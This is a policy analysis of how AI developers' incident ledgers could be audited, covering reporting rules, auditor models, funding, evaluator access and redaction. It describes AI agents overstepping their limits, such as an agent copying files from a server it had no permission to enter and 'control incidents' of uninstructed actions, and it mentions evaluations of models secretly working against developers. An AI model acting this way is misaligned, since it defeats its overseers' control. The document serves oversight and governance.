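The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also uncertain and may not cover the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other.

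GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to tell whose agent acted, and rules on what data developers must keep. A ledger would supply much of that data. To encourage candid early reports, GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it comes forward.

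### The federal practices and the reporting process

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST (standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (civilian network protection) published voluntary guidance that comes closer to covering these events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for preventing, detecting and reporting incidents.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits on its task or on human oversight, whether or not an outsider is harmed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If the repair agent in the earlier example tried to copy 40 files from a server it had no permission to enter, that would probably be a control incident if it succeeded and a near miss if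 the server refused the login.

Other definitions are based on harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, so even the successful login might count as one. A ledger that recorded the limit the agent broke and any harm that followed in separate fields would let examiners apply either definition.

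The guidance excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the agent read. A ledger should include these actions too, because staff may not know the cause when they first write the entry. The distinction makes sense when investigators look for causes.

The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis, according to Hoefer. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. NIST is also considering how to adapt its log management guidance for AI, including how to record events over a model's life, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The revised guidance could become a starting point for a ledger format.

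The White House's Super Intelligence Force is working on a separate process. In early October it told developers that reporting incidents was a national security duty but specified no penalties, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. At its first formal meeting, according to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to work out how developers should report. The group warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

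By 12 November the group was urging agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as meant for companies whose defences an AI attack overwhelms, so it is unclear whether a developer would benefit if its own agent did the damage. Michael was then still working with the companies on reporting protocols, and no finished protocol seems to have appeared since.

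A mandatory rule could take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law that would make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The final rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

### Who should receive confidential reports

The office that punishes false ledger entries should not also receive confidential reports. An engineer who finds a gap in the monitoring has little reason to report it to an office that can fine the company. Hoefer notes that a candid report could be as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The FAA gave up running its own reporting system for much the same reason, and people have kept submitting reports to ASRS for 50 years.

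Current US arrangements don't clearly separate receiving incident reports from enforcing the law. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is preparing possible legal action against AI companies, belongs to the Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department has set up its own group to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that this group is also the department's main contact with the Force. NIST would be a more natural recipient of incident reports because, like NASA in aviation, it has expertise but doesn't police the industry.

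Separation needs limits, or developers could use confidential reports to escape their other duties. A report should not replace the ledger entry or a prompt warning to the victims. The office could not see the report, but it could still punish the developer using evidence it found itself. As in ASRS, the protection would not cover crimes or deliberate acts, and falsifying the ledger would be among these exclusions. Employees should be able to report without their employer's approval, since company lawyers may remove the most useful details.

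The main drawback is that the office will miss some violations that another public body knows about. An engineer might report to that body that a team carelessly left a break-in out of the ledger. The body could warn other developers about the fault, but it couldn't tell the office which ledger to examine, and a random sample of entries can't reveal a missing one. The government would also have to pay for two groups of experts when there are barely enough for one. These drawbacks seem worth accepting because, without protection, the engineer probably wouldn't have reported the omission to anyone.

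Hiding the source of a report will also be harder than in aviation. NASA can conceal one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who follows the news would recognise Anthropic in an account of an agent that filed visa applications, even with every name removed. The recipient could withhold the details until several developers had reported similar faults, but the other companies would get a vaguer warning in the meantime.

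## Who would run the auditing office

The office that inspects ledgers should be separate from the body that receives confidential reports, but that leaves open who should run it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency to oversee frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a self-regulatory organisation that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, promotes competing private auditors with government licences. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have a similar plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body of their own.

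These proposals mostly concern tests on models, so applying them to ledgers is an inference. Most of the table's answers about dismissal and hiring are also inferences.

| Form | Who appoints its leaders | Who can compel records | Who can dismiss it | How fast it can hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency (Amodei; ARI) | Elected politicians | The agency, under its own law | Politicians, by replacing its leaders or cutting its budget | Slowly, unless the law frees it from normal pay and hiring rules |
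| Self-regulatory organisation (Hassabis) | Unsettled, but most board members would be independent experts | The organisation, once membership is compulsory | The government agency that supervises it | Quickly, at industry pay |
| Approved private auditors (Fathom; Hadfield and Clark) | Each firm's owners | The government, since an auditor has only its contract | The government, by revoking a licence, or the developer, by hiring another firm | Quickly, but few qualified firms exist |
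| Non-profit owned by the developers (closest to the three companies' plan) | The developers | Nobody, if a member refuses | The developers, by withdrawing their money | Quickly, at industry pay |

The bodies that could hire fastest would have the least power to demand a developer's records. A mixed form could reduce this trade-off. The PCAOB, for instance, is a private nonprofit, but a government agency appoints its board. An AI office with the same structure could pay more than the civil service does, and the developers it inspected would have no say in who led it.

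### A government agency

In a June essay, Amodei argued for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay, in which independent evaluators would assess each model and the government could block its release if they found an unacceptable risk.

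ARI would give the government more of the work, at least to begin with, and would let private auditors in by stages:

1. Government examiners carry out every inspection, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private auditors exists yet.
2. For each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, the developer faces a government examination and another by an approved auditor of its choice.
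3. Two approved auditors examine the developer for each type of risk. The developer picks one and the government assigns the other.

Work would move to private auditors only where the regulator certified that enough qualified ones existed. The government would always do some examinations itself, so that its staff could repeat an auditor's work and spot poor auditors.

ARI would let private auditors judge whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough. Comparing ledger entries with their evidence is closer to the work ARI would give private auditors, because examiners check facts against a fixed standard. The government would still decide whether the recorded conduct was safe.

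Hiring is the main practical difficulty. ARI expects that a government agency could maintain deep expertise but probably couldn't hire enough staff to examine every developer continuously. Among other options, it suggests housing the examiners in an institution with special hiring and pay powers, such as a national laboratory.

Political misuse is a more serious objection. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but had to disable both models worldwide. TechCentral reports that Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that the company said had no rules or protocol. Critics can reasonably ask what would stop an administration from using a powerful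 AI agency in the same way against companies it disliked.

ARI proposes legal limits on the new agency. An emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits would restrain the agency, but they wouldn't remove the export-control powers that Lutnick used.

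An office that only inspected ledgers would have less power to abuse, since it couldn't halt a model. But it could inspect one company every month and leave a rival alone. A random draw that anyone can rerun prevents favouritism in the choice of entries, but not in the choice of companies. The law should therefore set how often the office inspects each developer and the minimum number of entries it draws. Politicians could still weaken the office by cutting its budget, as the PCAOB's recent history shows.

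### A self-regulatory organisation

In a plan published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

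Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, though xAI's Elon Musk called it only a good starting point.

The voluntary stage would work less well for ledgers than for model tests. Hassabis told Axios that developers would see being tested as a mark of prestige, because it would signal that their models mattered. Letting outsiders read a record of failed safety tests and break-ins seems less likely to bring prestige. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, considers a standard that companies are free to ignore only a suggestion. He pointed to international financial bodies whose standards worked because members faced consequences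 for breaking them.

Critics also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Hassabis would guard against this with an independent majority on the board and government supervision. These would help, but the board's independence depends on who chooses the experts, and many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or recently did.

### The plan for a body without government supervision

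The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. On 15 September, OpenAI said that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

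Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The details come from unnamed sources, and the companies don't appear to have announced a launch since.

The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. This would let the largest developers define what counts as an incident and decide who is qualified to look for one. The authority's enforcement powers are unsettled, as is its relationship with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that already tests frontier models.

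Another weakness is that the first round of assessments is not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, according to a report by The Information relayed by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people in the industry worry that the authority could become a barrier for such competitors. Their absence would also leave a large gap in a common ledger's records.

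The case for letting the industry lead is that it has expertise and can move quickly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the White House accord on similar grounds. Companies can adapt voluntary commitments as the technology changes, and they can choose auditors without the problems of government licensing. The Federal Trade Commission might also be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, but the promise has to be specific. The commission could do little with a pledge to keep "robust" records, whereas a pledge to deposit a root hash every hour would be easy to check.

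### Competing auditors approved by the government

In Fathom's model, the government sets a level of safety and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether AI systems meet it. Developers that take part gain a mark of trust and clearer legal protection. The IVOs compete for developers' business, which is supposed to encourage better methods of checking. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two members of Congress released on 4 June, includes a version of this model. CAISI would license the IVOs, and an IVO that found a serious breach would notify federal and state attorneys general, who could go to court.

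Drawing on the example of credit-rating agencies, Scholl expects such auditors to sell fast, low-cost audits that enforce only the minimum rules. Fines may be too small to deter them. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid just $745,000. Customers may not demand strict audits, since much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on other people.

AI auditors already feel some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him as saying that auditors want the companies to keep working with them.

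Supporters of private auditors have three main answers to this kind of objection:

- **Stronger licences.** Fathom wants government-licensed evaluators with protections for their financial independence. It calls OpenAI's plan the weakest of those it compares, because each developer would retain its own auditor without such protections.
- **Penalties short of dropping a client.** According to Scholl, Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties. Fathom's version has no such power, so an auditor that wanted to punish a developer would have to give up its own income from that client.
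- **Compulsory checks for the gravest risks.** Fathom would not leave participation optional where the stakes are catastrophic. It also concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary checks more naturally than mandatory ones.

Fathom's concession applies here because a competitive market is less suited to a scheme like a compulsory ledger for the largest developers.

The government could instead assign the auditors, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition meant to produce better methods. That loss matters when auditors are inventing new tests for models, but it would matter less for a ledger, because every auditor would use the same format and the same rules for sampling entries. ARI's third stage keeps some competition, and a large difference between the two auditors' findings would prompt a review.

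### What the states have set up

California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI systems when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state if they assess whether a company's internal controls comply with California law. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. Nine days later, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) brought forward the deadlines for the state's Government Operations Agency, which must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. Registration becomes compulsory at the start of 2029.

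According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. The last rule covers people who move from a company to its auditor. In the KPMG case the inspector moved the other way, so an office would need a rule for both directions, as ARI proposes.

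Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. An audit under SB 813 would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome of a lawsuit over harm from a model, which gives developers a fairly modest reason to pay for an audit.

The executive order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, including whether to place IVOs inside developers' offices. Newsom released the resulting report on 18 November. Its four outside advisers included Hadfield, a leading supporter of private verification. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards and could order an emergency shutdown. Developers would have to undergo independent checks during training, development and deployment.

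According to CalMatters, the report recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, which would address a large part of Scholl's objection. The legislature would have to pass these recommendations into law. If it does, the baseline standards would be a good place to require a common ledger format.

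Two other states have taken smaller steps, according to Fathom, which has an interest in presenting them as progress. In April, Virginia ordered a formal study of the IVO model. In May, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets the safety goals and independent experts check whether products meet them. Neither measure requires developers to open their records.

### What nine other industries suggest

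Public auditors could do some tasks and private auditors others. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only assess the auditors.

The paper attributes the difference mainly to how dangerous a failure would be and how sensitive the evidence is. Where the danger and sensitivity are lower, cost and speed matter more, and private auditors often already have the staff and skills. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies directly carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. A supervised private market could handle security audits, audits of how a company is run,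 and tests that need only ordinary access.

Inspecting a ledger falls between these categories. It resembles an audit of how a company is run, which the paper would mostly leave to private firms. But the evidence behind an entry may include transcripts from an unreleased model or the details of a security hole. The paper's reasoning implies that public examiners should check those entries themselves and that private auditors could check routine approvals.

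The comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked. They assumed that a regime works best when its auditors suit the industry's conditions, then looked at who does the auditing now. An industry could have public inspectors for historical reasons and still be badly inspected. The paper also estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit AI, but it calls its staffing figures rough first approximations.

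### Splitting the work between several bodies

The same body does not have to control the ledger's format, draw and check the samples, and punish developers. Suppose an examiner finds that an entry reports one copied file when an agent copied forty. If the examiner's office also controlled the format, it could avoid a fight with a powerful company by making the file count optional. If it also set the fines, it could quietly settle the case to hide that its previous inspection had missed the same fault.

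If separate bodies defined the format, checked the entries and imposed penalties, each decision would leave a record that somebody else could check. The format's owner would have defined the field before anyone knew about the case. The office would establish that the entry was false and send its evidence to a government agency. The agency would hear the developer's defence and decide on a penalty, which the developer could appeal in court. Because the office couldn't shut a company down, it could be private without raising the legal doubts that surround private bodies with that power.

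Other countries and states are considering similar divisions of responsibility. In California's plan, the state would write the safety standards, licensed organisations would develop and run tests based on them, and state officials would order any shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Australian plan for a new regulator to enforce the rules while the country's AI Safety Institute supplies technical expertise. The Australian government has not yet published a draft law.

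Someone would also have to set the audit standards, which would specify how many entries examiners draw, how quickly a developer must produce evidence and what happens if the evidence is missing. An office that set its own standards could relax them whenever it was short of staff. For example, if it designed its samples to detect a fault rate of 5% instead of 1%, it could draw 59 entries instead of 299 and still claim 95% confidence.

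A small separate board could prevent this. It could also set the extra ledger rules for large AI developers, so that the office would not enforce rules it had written. A version of SB 813 would have created a similar body. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a commission would have written minimum standards for AI audits and more demanding ones reflecting the best current practice. The law that Newsom signed has the Government Operations Agency set the criteria for IVOs instead.

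Financial auditing only partly supports so much separation. A private board writes the accounting rules, but the PCAOB writes audit standards, inspects auditors and punishes them. Combining these tasks helps because inspectors learn which rules fail in practice and can change them quickly. A separate board would need regular reports from the office and a deadline for answering the office's requests. ARI proposes a similar exchange, in which examiners' findings inform the next revision of the safety standards but the regulator decides what to change.

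Dividing the work would also use up scarce experts and create delays. The office might prove that a developer had falsified its ledger, and the enforcement agency might then leave the file unopened for a year because it was overworked or under political pressure. The law could give the agency a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to bring a case or explain in writing why it had not.

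## How the office is paid, what it may see and what it may publish

An office that only inspects can still embarrass a developer, so the developer has a reason to influence the office's budget, what its examiners read and what they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating these points with outside evaluators, and their agreements show what a law would have to settle in advance.

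### Four sources of money

In the simplest arrangement, a developer pays an evaluator it has chosen. Anthropic did this in September, when it hired Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such work had no settled funding system. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

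| Source | Example | Who can stop the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees to a chosen auditor | Anthropic and Accenture | The developer | A harsh finding can cost the auditor its client |
| A levy paid into a common pool | The PCAOB's support fee | Whoever approves the levy | Developers may lobby to keep it small |
| Public funds | The UK's AI Security Institute | The government | Budgets change with politics |
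| Philanthropy | METR | Donors | Donors may have interests of their own |

Philanthropy seems to be the funding source with the fewest conflicts of interest, but it hasn't protected METR from doubts about its independence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, only model access and free computing credits from the companies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The credits also raise doubts, because METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach ran on credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. A shared office would need a budget large enough to buy its own computing power.

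### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years, leaving the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

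1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant had no say over the payment.
3. Technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, which are fine solids such as soot. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%, so nearly nine in ten violators had passed their audits.

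Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the plants assigned to them at random. That suggests the new system changed auditors' behaviour rather than just attracting more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, compared with plants under the old system. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations and could now see who was committing them.

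The outcome in Gujarat was better than the one for lorry drivers, whose electronic logs became more accurate without measurably reducing crashes. One likely reason is that Gujarat's auditors measured the harm itself, while the drivers' devices measured only hours. A ledger would be more like the drivers' devices, so honest inspection could make its records accurate without making the models safer.

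The experiment also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it can't show which mattered most. A law that copied only central payment would be relying on a measure that nobody has tested on its own. Still, a shared office could adopt all three at little cost by assigning examiners to developers by lot, paying them from a common pool, and having a second team repeat some of their checks.

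### How a levy could work

A levy on covered developers is probably the best way to fill that pool, because developers can afford it and none of them could withhold its share. The formula needs care, because charging for each ledger entry would let developers save money by recording less, and letting the office keep the fines would give it a reason to find fault.

Training compute is a safer basis for fees because the law requires measuring it anyway. Suppose the office costs $60 million a year and there are six covered developers. They could split half the cost equally, at $5 million each, and divide the other half in proportion to their training compute. A developer with 40% of the total compute would pay $17 million, and one with 2% would pay $5.6 million. Setting the budget for several years at a time would make it harder for a legislature or regulator to punish the office for one unwelcome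 report.

### What evaluators could see in autumn 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give outsiders "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that on 5 October both companies were still negotiating the details and wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

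CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require some redactions. The top tier, which Anthropic gave METR on 15 October, adds access similar to an employee's.

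OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines, and for how long | Access to staff and records | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports, after redactions |
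| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a second study is under discussion | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | After redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | Selected models, test results and approved researchers | Nothing about models used only internally |
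| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", not defined further | General findings; the main readers are OpenAI's own staff |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have, except customer data, legal advice and model designs | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow | Needs approval |
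| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Meant to be comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in September | Anthropic may approve reports by evaluators new to it |

Critics quickly objected that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* adds that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that OpenAI can approve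 individual members of some teams.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

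That may well be true, and the access appears to be wider than most outsiders had a year earlier. But an employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without permission, so the critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out a gap that matters more for a ledger: none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices. Anthropic compared that arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where government inspectors have permanent desks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and no law stops it from withdrawing it, whereas a bank can't send its inspectors away.

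### The evaluators' own conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. It asks that:

- evaluators have no significant other business with the companies, and no payment that depends on their findings;
- each company admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree;
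- evaluators disclose their methods and the limits of their access, and speak directly to the company's board;
- companies not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, by lawsuits or by cutting their funding;
- evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private talks with staff.

Few of the autumn agreements seem to meet all of these rules. Accenture also helps businesses use Claude under a partnership with Anthropic, which would seem to conflict with the rule against other business. Goodfire's work partly serves OpenAI's engineers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined.

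Apollo Research's published norms go into more detail about its own staff. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of evaluating it, and as few people as practical see sensitive information. Both rules would suit a shared office. The request for several evaluators is harder to satisfy, because a shared office is one body. The office could publish its examiners' disagreements, and developers should continue to let independent evaluators test their models.

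### The dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to staff is valuable only if they can answer safely. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also taken part in the investigation.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It described a serious breach of trust but gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

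The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

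Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation, of passing the information to reporters. Greenblatt denies doing so. Balesni and Korbak had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he sent.

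Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and had reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since the evidence is private and the disappearing messages may be gone. But the dispute can do harm either way. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. An engineer who has watched the dispute may decide it is safest to give an examiner short answers.

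### Contact with staff

A ledger law could remove much of this uncertainty by authorising the office to receive company information. Employees could then answer an examiner's questions about an entry without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The office would provide a secure channel, so that nobody would need a private app, and keep a record of each conversation, so that a developer couldn't later falsely claim a leak. Interviews should take place without a manager or company lawyer unless the employee wants one.

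The law should also protect people from being dismissed for speaking to the office. It could follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which employees who report fraud have to show only that the report contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A developer could still dismiss someone for selling secrets, but it would have to show its evidence to a judge.

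Apollo agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An audit office should refuse this restriction. Requiring other evidence is sensible, since employees can be mistaken, but the power to confirm a statement or decline to gives OpenAI too much influence over what the public learns. The office should treat an interview as a lead, use it to demand records, and decide for itself when it has enough evidence.

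### Reading the records securely

Examiners should read transcripts and other sensitive evidence on the developer's premises, using machines that aren't connected to the internet. They would take away only their notes and the hashes of what they read. They would need to install their own search software, because a developer's tools might not show everything.

Reuters reported two other precautions under discussion in October. One was to have the company's employees watch evaluators as they work. This would protect secrets but also let the company learn what the evaluators suspect and which colleagues they visit. A guard who checks for copied files at the exit would reveal less to the company.

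The other rule was to stop people from working inside two laboratories at the same time. A shared office could apply this rule by assigning each examiner to one developer for perhaps a year, with a gap before the next. This would lose some of the benefit of a common format, but a small central group could still compare findings across developers after examiners had removed the technical details.

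Using AI reviewers from several developers could create another leak, because sending OpenAI's transcripts to a model on Google's servers would give them to a rival. The office would have to run every model on isolated machines, under a contract or legal order requiring suppliers to provide the weights in a secure form. If suppliers refused, the office could use open-weight models, which anyone can download, but these are usually somewhat less capable.

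### Redaction that can't hide a bad finding

Publication rules have changed a good deal within one year. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Under Apollo's November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

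The remaining weakness is that OpenAI can ask the office to remove evidence that supports a conclusion, so readers may have to take the conclusion on trust. Suppose an examiner writes: "An agent used a password stored on server A to copy 40 files from server C. The developer recorded one file." The developer could reasonably ask the office to withhold the servers' names and the location of the password until it has fixed the security flaw. The published version would read: "An agent used a stored password to copy 40 files from a server it had no permission to enter. The developer recorded one file." The developer could not remove the number 40 or the fact that its entry was false.

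Four rules would make this routine:

1. The law lists the permitted reasons for redaction, such as security, trade secrets and personal data.
2. Someone at the office who did not write the report decides each request within a fixed time, perhaps 14 days.
3. The public version marks each gap and gives the reason, along with a date for reviewing it.
4. Error rates, the number of missing records and the overall conclusion always stay in.

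The full report should go to the developer's board and the enforcement agency, as the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on access to boards implies. A dispute over a redaction should never delay the rest of the report.

### Board members, appeals and a check on the office

Fixed, staggered terms would make it harder for one administration to replace the whole board at once, but they are not enough by themselves. PCAOB members have five-year terms, but since a 2010 Supreme Court decision the SEC has been able to remove them without cause. A law could at least require the government to publish its reasons for a removal and fill the vacancy within a set time.

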